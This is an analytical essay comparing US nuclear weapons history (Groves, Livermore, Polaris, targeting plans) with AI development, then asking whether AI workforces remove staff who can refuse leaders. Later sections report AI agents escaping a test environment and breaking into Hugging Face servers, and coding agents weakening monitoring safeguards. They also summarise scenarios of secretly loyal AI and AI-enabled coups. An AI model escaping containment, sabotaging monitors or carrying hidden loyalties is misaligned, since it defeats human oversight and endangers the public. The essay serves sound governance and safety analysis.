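The Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret effort to build the atomic bomb, came closer to having a single decision-maker than any later American weapons programme. In September 1942 the Army gave command of it to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. Within days he got the highest priority for scarce materials by threatening to tell President Roosevelt that the War Production Board was obstructing the project. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but only a few senior officials supervised Groves, and most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for.

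Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. That made his orders hard to question, but it also kept workers from noticing danger. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, staff did not know what they were handling and stored it in quantities that could have started a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè spotted the problem on a visit, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, sent Richard Feynman to explain it to the staff.

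The Navy had little part in the project but ran a small enrichment programme, in which the physicist Philip Abelson separated uranium isotopes between a hot and a cold surface. In spring 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, learned how well this worked and told Groves that Abelson's product could feed the Army's struggling plants. Groves ordered a much larger version for Oak Ridge. The plant made the Hiroshima bomb ready perhaps a week sooner, and Groves later said he would have started earlier if he had understood the method's possibilities. The Navy had kept developing a method that the Army had neglected, though secrecy delayed its use.

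The project had begun as a race against Germany. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but Groves did not slow the project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left that December because he saw no further reason to build the weapon. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The war with Japan still gave everyone else a reason to hurry, so this is an imperfect test of what happens when a rival drops out. It suggests, though, that a project can continue after the race that justified it has ended.

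Other scientists objected to how the government meant to use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before any attack on a city. Its members warned that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. Groves, who had the most authority over the project and the widest view of it, thought the Soviet Union could need as many as twenty. It needed four, with help from secrets passed by Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two Los Alamos physicists.

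Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, considered a demonstration of the bomb and advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July the physicist Leo Szilard gathered 70 signatures for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. To keep it from Truman, Groves held the petition until 1 August, when Truman was abroad. Truman probably never saw it, though it might not have changed his mind.

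### Four years without a nuclear rival

In January 1947 a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the factories, laboratories and bombs. When its chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman that April, the president was shocked to learn that the United States had only about a dozen bombs, none of them assembled. Officials considered the number so secret that they left it out of the written report and told Truman aloud.

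The US programme had slowed down after the war because many scientists had gone back to their universities and the reactors that made plutonium had developed faults. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter in a history of the hydrogen bomb, traces some of the later bottlenecks to the temporary nature of the wartime organisation. In the single-leader argument, the leader deliberately uses part of its lead to work on safety, whereas the US programme lost time to these problems without anyone deciding to slow down.

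The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs. They pointed out that a team of about 40 needed two days to assemble one and could hardly practise with weapons that civilians kept locked up. Lilienthal feared that whoever held the bombs would end up deciding when to use them. In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary and his colleagues asked Truman to give the military custody, and he refused. According to Lilienthal's diary, the president told them that "this isn't a military weapon".

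Truman gave way in April 1951, during the Korean War, and released nine bombs to the Air Force. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, calls this "a break in civilian custody". By the early 1960s the armed forces held the great majority of the stockpile. The bombs had stayed in civilian custody through the Berlin crisis, when the country had about 50 of them and no nuclear rival. The Korean War and the growth of the arsenal beyond what a few vaults could hold ended that arrangement.

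The Air Force and the Navy were meanwhile fighting over who would deliver the bombs. Truman held down defence spending, so one service's gain was usually another's loss. In April 1949 the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, cancelled the *United States*, a giant aircraft carrier meant to launch nuclear bombers, five days after workers laid its keel. The Air Force kept its long-range bomber, the B-36. An anonymous document then accused Johnson of corruption over the bomber. Its author turned out to be a civilian in the Navy Department, and a House committee found no evidence for the charge.

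The quarrel peaked that autumn in what newspapers called the "revolt of the admirals". Between 6 and 21 October, 36 people testified to the House Armed Services Committee about atomic weapons and the country's defence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Admiral Arthur Radford called the B-36 a "billion-dollar blunder", and another admiral condemned the atomic bombing of cities as immoral. At the end of the month, Truman removed the head of the Navy, Louis Denfeld, who had sided with them.

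The admirals had a serious point, since in May 1949 a committee of officers from all three services had secretly concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. But within a few years the Navy had nuclear bombers on its own carriers, and its moral objection faded. Krasner doubted that officials' jobs determine their opinions, but the admirals are a good example of officials whose jobs did.

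Despite these disputes, the United States could still have used its few bombs if Truman had ordered it to. But during the nuclear monopoly, its leaders never settled what they wanted to achieve with it, and the services spent its last months fighting over budgets.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort on the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb gets most of its energy by fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

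The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. They put the chance of building one within five years at better than even if the country made an imaginative and concerted effort, but they objected that it would have no use except to destroy whole cities, and that existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super. They recommended producing more nuclear material and better small weapons for the battlefield instead.

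The members disagreed about what to promise. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super without conditions. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. Both groups proposed something close to the third and fourth steps of the single-leader argument, in which a country with a large advantage slows down and tries to bring its rival along.

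The commissioners also split, three to two, against building the Super, and told Truman that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The military chiefs and the leading members of Congress's atomic energy committee wanted the bomb. So did Lawrence and the physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed for it since the war. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Lawrence and his allies "can only be described as drooling at the prospect".

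On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he told them to go ahead. This supports Krasner's view of presidents, since Truman settled in minutes an argument that had divided his officials for three months. His question also suggests that the Soviet threat mattered more to him than any agency's budget.

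Herbert York, a physicist who later ran Livermore, thought Truman had chosen wrongly. The summary of his 1975 Scientific American article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes the committee's opposition as "basically correct". York argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test, protected by its stock of atomic bombs, and still built its own hydrogen bomb in time. His verdict carries some weight because he had spent years building hydrogen bombs. But Truman had to decide without knowing, as York later did, how slowly the Soviet work had gone. Both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, so American restraint alone would not have prevented the race.

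Opposing the Super harmed Oppenheimer. At his security hearing in 1954, a lawyer asked whether the committee had opposed only a crash programme. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he answered, "No. It opposed the program." He had trouble defending his claim that the members had been surprisingly unanimous, because Glenn Seaborg, who was away, had written beforehand that he reluctantly leaned towards building the bomb. Teller testified against him. The commission withdrew his clearance, largely because of his past associations and doubts about his truthfulness. Future advisers could see the risk of being on the losing side of such a dispute.

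### How Teller got a second laboratory

Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow and wanted another laboratory to compete with it. Personal grievances also played a part. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director, would not let Teller run the engineering of Mike, the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) describes Bradbury's decision as fully justified. It reports that Teller stayed away from the test and refused to sign the patent alongside the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

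Los Alamos had taken a long time to develop the hydrogen bomb. *The Super, The System, and Its Critical Problems*, from the same history of the bomb, counts ten years between Fermi's first suggestion and the Mike test. But until 1951 the laboratory had concentrated on the "Classical Super", a design that Teller had championed and that did not work. A second laboratory devoted to his ideas in 1947 might only have put more people to work on the same design.

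The commission resisted Teller's campaign until the Air Force took his side in late 1951. The Air Force's chief scientist, David Griggs, wanted faster work on the hydrogen bomb and had known Lawrence since their wartime radar research. Popular histories give much of the credit to a briefing Teller gave the defence secretary, but *The Second Weapons Lab* (Physics and History, 2020) questions that story. Hacker's detailed account, *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (1993), gives a larger role to Lawrence and to a machine that failed.

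After the Soviet test, Lawrence persuaded the commission to pay for a giant particle accelerator that would make scarce nuclear materials. It was too big for his Berkeley laboratory, so he put the prototype on a disused naval air base at Livermore, 40 miles away. Prospectors soon found plenty of uranium in Colorado, new reactors were expected to make the same materials more cheaply, and in August 1952 the commission ended the programme. By then Lawrence had a large secure site and a group of young physicists, York among them, who had measured the temperature of a fusion reaction in a 1951 bomb test.

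In December 1951 Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, asked Lawrence about a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence sent York to canvass its supporters and in February showed Teller around Livermore. Lawrence's proposal was small and cheap, with people ready to start, and Hewlett and Duncan describe him as having been unusually independent of the government since before the war. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, later testified that the plan and Lawrence's role in it together had helped to change their minds. Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 staff and a projected budget of $600,000.

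The people who created the Livermore laboratory disagreed about its purpose. In Bartman's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023), Mark Herrmann, a programme director there, says the country founded it "explicitly" to provide competition. That was Teller's aim, but the commission had approved a branch that would support Los Alamos with measurements and tests, and York's first plan was similar. Well-informed people could therefore have given either reason for why "the United States" wanted a second laboratory.

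### Competing for warheads

Livermore's early bombs failed. A 1953 test in Nevada was so weak that it left part of its steel tower bent but standing, and photographs of the tower circulated widely. Bartman writes that scientists at Los Alamos, still annoyed that newspapers had credited Livermore with the hydrogen bomb Los Alamos had built, were "gleeful".

The next failure, the Koon test in the Pacific in 1954, shows that Livermore was itself divided. As its designers' calculations improved, they changed the device, and Teller worried that they were spoiling his idea. The laboratory therefore planned to test both versions, according to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020). Fallout from another American test contaminated the site for Teller's version, so the modified one went first. Livermore had no proven atomic bomb to set it off, so it used one from Los Alamos. The device produced about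 a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore cancelled the other test.

Early failures that might have closed a private company did not force Livermore out of its contest with Los Alamos, because Teller, the Air Force and Congress all wanted the weaker laboratory to continue. Livermore's staff passed 1,000 in 1954, and its budget doubled in a year to $14 million. Hacker concludes that the failures had little effect on its growth.

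In the doctoral thesis *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis explained how Los Alamos and Livermore competed. The armed forces decided which warheads they wanted, Congress supported competition, and an informal rule discouraged the laboratories from duplicating each other's work. Los Alamos already had the reliable designs. Since the rule discouraged Livermore from copying them, it had to offer something Los Alamos would not, and it tended to propose lighter or more daring weapons. The rule saved money by limiting duplication, but it also gave Livermore a reason to take technical risks.

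Livermore's risk-taking succeeded with Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile. At a naval conference in 1956, Teller promised a one-megaton warhead, equal to a million tons of TNT, that would be less than a tenth the size of any existing one and ready within five years. Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* traces Livermore's reputation to that promise. The Navy gave the laboratory the job in June 1957 and received the first 16 warheads in July 1960. The submarine *George Washington* went on patrol with them that November, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998).

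The light warhead that the Navy got from the contest met its deadline, but its design might have produced a partial nuclear explosion in an accident. A ban on testing that began in November 1958 made it hard to develop a safer design. Livermore instead put a wire inside the core to prevent a chain reaction, and a motor pulled the wire out when the crew armed the weapon. This probably made the warhead safe, but in the mid-1960s engineers found that the wire could become brittle and break, and they feared that most warheads of one version would not work.

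Los Alamos exploded Mike, the first hydrogen bomb, on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. These dates make it hard to believe that the rivalry produced the bomb sooner, though Washington Monthly reports that historians think it did. Bradbury's staff may have worked harder because Teller was campaigning for a competitor, but Livermore itself contributed little to the first bomb.

### Two missiles for one job

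The armed services also competed to build the same kind of weapon. In November 1955 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, authorised two missiles with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army would build Jupiter, at first with the Navy. The two missiles used closely related engines and the same warhead.

Bendor and Hammond's argument for parallel teams gives a sound reason for starting both programmes. But it supports putting only one into production, since the buyer is supposed to choose between them.

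Wilson never chose between Thor and Jupiter. In November 1956 he ruled that only the Air Force could operate missiles of that range, but let the Army go on developing Jupiter. An Army colonel, John Nickerson, leaked secret papers to attack the decision and faced a court martial. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the following month Wilson's successor ordered both missiles into production. The Air Force ended up operating the Jupiters, which it had not wanted. It put 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. President Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw the ones in Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis.

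Michael Armacost, in *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969), treated the dispute as political bargaining in which neither service could impose its choice. Sputnik ended the dispute in 1957 by making money available for both sides. An outside threat is expected to unite a divided state, and this one did bring agreement, but only to build what both services wanted instead of choosing between them.

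The Navy left the Jupiter programme in 1956 because a liquid-fuelled missile was dangerous aboard a ship, and because solid fuel and Teller's promised warhead made a better missile, Polaris, possible. Many admirals feared that Polaris would take money from carriers. Harvey Sapolsky, in *The Polaris System Development* (1972), attributed the programme's success partly to the political skill of the office that ran it. The office became famous for PERT, a computerised scheduling method, but Sapolsky found that PERT did less to manage the work than to convince Congress and the Pentagon that the office needed no interference. As principals, Congress and the Pentagon were judging their agent's effort by a display the agent had put on for them.

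### One plan for every bomb

By the late 1950s several commanders had nuclear weapons and plans for using them. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, and the commanders in Europe and the Pacific each chose their own targets. Their lists overlapped, so two aircraft from different commands might attack the same airfield, and the first explosion might destroy the second plane.

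Drawing on declassified papers, David Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that presidents set broad nuclear policy but had little control over how the Air Force turned it into targets. Intelligence officers kept finding more airfields, factories and bases. Planners wanted at least one weapon for each, and often more to be sure of destroying it. The longer list then justified a request for more weapons, and once those arrived, planners could assign them to targets that had been too minor before.

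Strategic Air Command proposed to end the duplication by taking control of the Polaris submarines, but the Navy refused. In August 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, chose a compromise. The Navy would keep its submarines, and a joint staff at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha would write a single plan for all the services. Strategic Air Command's commander would lead the staff, with an admiral as his deputy.

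The staff finished the first *Single Integrated Operational Plan* that December. It coordinated the targets and order of the attacks but did not remove the excess. An all-out strike would have sent more than 3,000 weapons to about 1,000 aiming points. The planners required near certainty of destroying each one and counted damage from blast but not from the fires that would follow. The Navy calculated that, under these rules, a city like Hiroshima would need about 500 kilotons, more than 30 times the yield of the bomb that had destroyed it.

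President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, studied the plan in Omaha and reported that it was excessive. Eisenhower, who had wanted a single plan to avoid leaving his successor with chaos, told an aide that the findings frightened him. The plan also called for attacking China along with the Soviet Union, even if China was not in the war. Merging several plans into one had left the president with less choice about how to use the result.

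### How much of the growth came from rivalry

The US government's declassified figures show how fast the stockpile grew. The Soviet figures are later estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | about 870 |
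| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |

The timing suggests that the Soviet threat was the main cause of the build-up. Truman approved large expansions of production in October 1949, October 1950 and January 1952, after the Soviet test and during the Korean War. New reactors and enrichment plants take years to build, so many of the bombs of the late 1950s came from decisions made in those crises. In remarks published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rosenberg himself described nuclear weapons as the growing foundation of Western defence against Soviet nuclear and conventional forces. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than matching the Soviet army.

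Better designs also made a difference before there was any rival. In spring 1948, Los Alamos tested bombs that used nuclear material more efficiently, and the stockpile more than tripled from 1948 to 1949.

Rivalry explains the size of the stockpile in the late 1950s better than it explains why the stockpile began to grow. The United States added more than 11,000 warheads in the two years to 1960, when the Soviet Union had about 1,600 in all. The integrated plan called for fewer than one in five of the American weapons. Many of the rest were not strictly surplus, since they included artillery shells to stop an invasion of Europe, depth charges to sink submarines and missiles to shoot down bombers. But each type gave a service or laboratory its own nuclear role, and nobody below the president had much reason to ask whether the country needed all of them.

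Service rivalry and the Soviet threat are hard to separate as causes of the stockpile's growth because the services also helped estimate that threat. In 1960 the Air Force predicted a much larger Soviet long-range missile force than the Army and Navy did, and a force that size would have justified more American bombers and missiles. The Soviet Union then had about four launchers ready. An explanation of the stockpile's growth based on intelligence estimates would therefore have partly reflected the Air Force's interests.

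The Soviet Union also built more nuclear weapons than it needed, despite having one ruling party and no public hearings, which suggests that American politics was not the only cause of overbuilding. It opened its own second weapons laboratory in 1955 and had about 40,000 warheads by 1986, more than the United States ever had.

A reasonable reading is that the threat started the expansion and set its general scale, while rivalry removed opportunities to stop it. When two services wanted different missiles, the easiest settlement was to buy both.

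### What rivalry improved

The best argument for the rivalry is Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile. Bombers and missiles at known bases are tempting targets for a surprise attack, and a country that fears losing them has a reason to fire first. A submarine at sea is very hard to find, so its commander can wait. If one service had controlled all nuclear weapons in 1955, it would probably have been the Air Force, which had little reason to build submarines. The Navy wanted its own role in nuclear strategy, and the submarines it built made the American arsenal safer from attack.

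The same interest led the Navy to criticise excess. Its planners calculated that 45 Polaris submarines, with 29 at sea at any time, could destroy 232 targets, enough to deter the Soviet Union. They were also trying to take money from the bombers, but their calculations gave civilian leaders an alternative to the Air Force's requirements. Kistiakowsky could use that alternative when he examined the plan in Omaha.

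The laboratories checked each other's work less than their admirers suggest. Teller said about a dispute in the 1970s, "The laboratories need each other to keep each other honest." But Bartman reports that they reviewed each other's work less often and less thoroughly while the country was still testing bombs, partly because each could test whether its own design worked. Regular reviews began after testing stopped in 1992. The two laboratories now examine each other's designs every year and keep separate computer codes so that one programming error will not mislead both.

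A rival's review can be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore's scientists judged the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, unsafe and advised against building it. According to Washington Monthly, they were mistaken. Los Alamos took the criticism as an insult. In the late 1980s, a Livermore scientist joked that "the Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy". Such hostility makes it easy for a laboratory to dismiss its rival's criticism even when the criticism is right.

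Competition gave Livermore a reason to promise a small warhead quickly, and the faulty wire in the Polaris warhead suggests that such promises can lead to defects. The lasting improvements came when the rivals had to look at each other's work, either because someone above them required it or because they lacked tests. A director of an AI project who wants rival teams to inspect each other's work would probably have to require it too.

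### How bombs differ from AI

Officials could count bombs. The number shocked Truman in 1947, and Kistiakowsky could compare the weapons in a plan with the damage they would do. Neither the capability of an AI system nor the care taken in building it has a comparable unit. If the military services could exaggerate their needs even when weapons could be counted, teams in an AI project should find it easier to exaggerate theirs.

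The government also owned every bomb and all the nuclear material in it, and neither laboratory could sell a warhead to anyone else. Public ownership removed the pressures a frontier AI lab faces from its customers, its investors and its interest in releasing products, but the military services and laboratories still had plenty to compete for.

The United States had very few nuclear weapons for most of its four-year monopoly. In 1947 it had fewer than a single Polaris submarine carried in 1960. The period is therefore better evidence about a government with a fragile lead than about one that could overpower everyone else. An AI project two years ahead might gain far more from its lead in that time, and the people inside it would have that much more to fight over.

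The bomb programme also differs from an AI race in where the danger lies. Most failed bomb designs did little harm, like the one that left a bent tower in Nevada. The worst accident of the period was the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, when a Los Alamos design exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The larger danger was that governments would use the finished weapons, so a laboratory that cut corners mainly risked its own reputation. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the disaster comes from the builder's own lack of care, so a team that cuts corners to beat an internal rival puts everyone at risk.

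## Whether automation removes staff who can refuse

Leaders need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay, leak or resign. General Groves could stop a petition from reaching President Truman, but he could not have built a bomb without scientists like those who signed it. A workforce of AI agents doing the jobs of employees, officials or soldiers could end that dependence. If the agents did as they were told, a leader who ordered a pause in AI training would get one, but a leader who wanted to seize power would also meet less resistance.

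### How staff limit a leader

Refusal works best when the person who refuses is hard to replace. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. Their refusal still mattered, because the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the hardliners who had seized power in Moscow. The hardliners could not find a willing substitute, and the coup soon collapsed.

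One person is enough for a leak. If 200 employees know about an abuse and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and it would fall further if the leader picked those ten.

Staff can also weaken an order without disobeying it. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on how AI was changing its own research, describes a case from August, when the company found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work on it to more secure systems. The next week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers found other uses for the chips, and training on other models made up about 85 per cent of the drop. This was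 compatible with securing Astra, but it would have undone most of the effect if a leader had wanted to reduce training overall.

### Protest at Google and dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2018 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed the letter, roughly one in twenty employees, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

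A much larger share of OpenAI's staff signed the letter of November 2023, but they were trying to remove a board. Google's employees were objecting to one small contract, when AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. Their success didn't stop Project Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying that they had disrupted its offices. In February 2025 it dropped its 2018 weapons pledge, and the staff had no way to hold Pichai to it.

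In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

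*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the two sides gave different reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared.

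The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

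Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule to tell an evaluator something important. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was without knowing what the researchers shared. Whichever side is right, an OpenAI employee who is unsure what to tell METR now has more reason to say nothing.

*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff's measured contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September, partly because of new hires and the Hugging Face incident. The dismissals therefore do not show that OpenAI was cutting back on safety work. However, a lab can employ more safety researchers while making each of them less willing to object.

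### Three dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups*

Google's employees had leverage because the company needed them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what might happen once leaders no longer need their staff. They considered AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but such AI could replace all of them.

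One danger is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect this by default, because the public and other officials would press for AI that follows the law. But leaders have the authority to push for AI that obeys them, and a crisis might give them an excuse. In one scenario, a lab builds an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. The AI could then obey an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, because no law forbids doing so.

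The second danger is a secretly loyal AI, which would appear to serve its institution while working for one person. Once a lab's internal models had such a loyalty, they could build it into their successors, and eventually into systems that the armed forces buy. Auditors might miss it if their own AI was weaker or the lab withheld its training data. In 2025 researchers could already train models to deceive users about the models' intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and creating it took a lot of technical work.

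The third danger is exclusive access to powerful AI. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best model to save time, and a president could demand it for national security. When AI does the research, few people need access to the model, so few would know what it can do. Whoever controls it could then use it to plan a political campaign, break into military systems or design weapons that no human engineer has seen.

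Forethought considers this much more likely if a single project is far ahead, because no rival would have AI good enough to check the leader's models and the government would depend on one supplier. Centralising development could reduce racing and improve security, but the report recommends avoiding it unless other risks make it necessary. This risk is a serious problem for the single-leader argument, because a long lead makes it easier both to slow down and to seize power.

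### Which staff a leader still needs

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report in November 2026, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It estimated how often agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives these figures, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
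| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the improvement may not come only from better models.

OpenAI therefore still needs many of its engineers. In the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention, and people still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means doing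 most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the figure. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

But researchers' bargaining power may already be falling. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount.

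Security depends less on human judgement than research does. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a further check, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Whoever controls the ranking that selects those 50 could keep evidence of an abuse out of them. Agents can also interfere with monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

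AI can also review contracts and draft legal opinions, and a leader who dislikes one opinion can rephrase the question or try another model. Human lawyers are harder to bypass. In March 2004, officials at the US Justice Department refused to certify part of a secret surveillance programme as lawful. President George W. Bush renewed the programme without their certification, but changed it after the acting attorney general and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. Legal work will still need human consent for as long as the law requires a named person to sign and that person is willing to read what the AI has written.

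Operations will need people for longer because someone has to replace failed chips and repair cooling systems. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. But robots would need to improve greatly to match people at all such tasks. Technicians may not be much of a check in the meantime, because they may not know what the machines they maintain are for, just as some workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were handling uranium.

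Soldiers may be the last people a leader can replace with machines, since armed forces are cautious about fully autonomous weapons and human operators are still responsible for using them lawfully. But a leader need not replace every soldier, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The need for soldiers' consent could therefore stop protecting a country while most of its army is still human.

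### From fewer staff to one will

An AI workforce would not settle disagreements among the people who command it. Even if the security chief, head of safety and chief diplomat who disagreed over whether to launch, delay or share a system had perfectly obedient agents instead of staff, each option would still lose to another by majority vote.

The agents would also need to know whom to obey when the three gave conflicting orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military robots must follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which comes first. A lab could likewise fail to specify whether its chief executive or its board comes first. When the two clashed at OpenAI in 2023, employees helped to settle the dispute by siding with the chief executive, Sam Altman. An AI workforce would settle such a dispute according to its training and instructions, so each side would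 have reason to fight for control of those instructions.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a coup leader could later replace even close allies with AI. Allies can foresee this, which gives them reason to demand a share of control early or to remove the leader while they still can. A project could therefore be most divided just before automation lets one person run it.

Automation could also make a leader's aims less stable. Today, a chief executive who wants to change a company's direction has to persuade managers and staff, which takes time and gives opponents a chance to object. With an obedient AI workforce, the executive could redirect the whole company in a day. That would help a leader who had just recognised a danger, but would make the leader's promises to rivals less reliable.

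Replacing staff produces a single will only if one person already has undisputed control, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, or wins it.

### Experts who are hard to replace

Automation may give some staff more power for a while. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. If AI replaces 190 of a lab's 200 researchers, the remaining ten may be able to stop its work by leaving together, and ten people can agree on a plan much more easily than 200 can. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years, which suggests how much a company will pay for an expert it thinks it needs.

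Some of these experts also want more caution. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. OpenAI would probably find it harder to ignore a refusal from him than refusals from dozens of junior engineers.

The leverage of a few experts who are hard to replace is a good reason to doubt that staff lose influence steadily as automation advances. But it is a weak long-term safeguard. A leader can afford to pay each of ten people far more than each of 200, and the experts may ask for money or shares instead of safety. They may also soon become replaceable. OpenAI researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights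 for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last, according to The Rundown AI.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also build AI that refuses some orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, to refuse to help anyone bypass a lab's security or insert secret loyalties, and to alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. Armies could require several officers to approve an order to a large group of autonomous weapons, and buy those weapons from more than one supplier.

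An AI workforce of this kind might be a stronger check than human staff. An agent has no salary to lose, and a company cannot intimidate it by dismissing its colleagues. It could also see far more of an organisation's work than any single whistleblower. But copies of one model might all miss the same abuse or accept the same false excuse.

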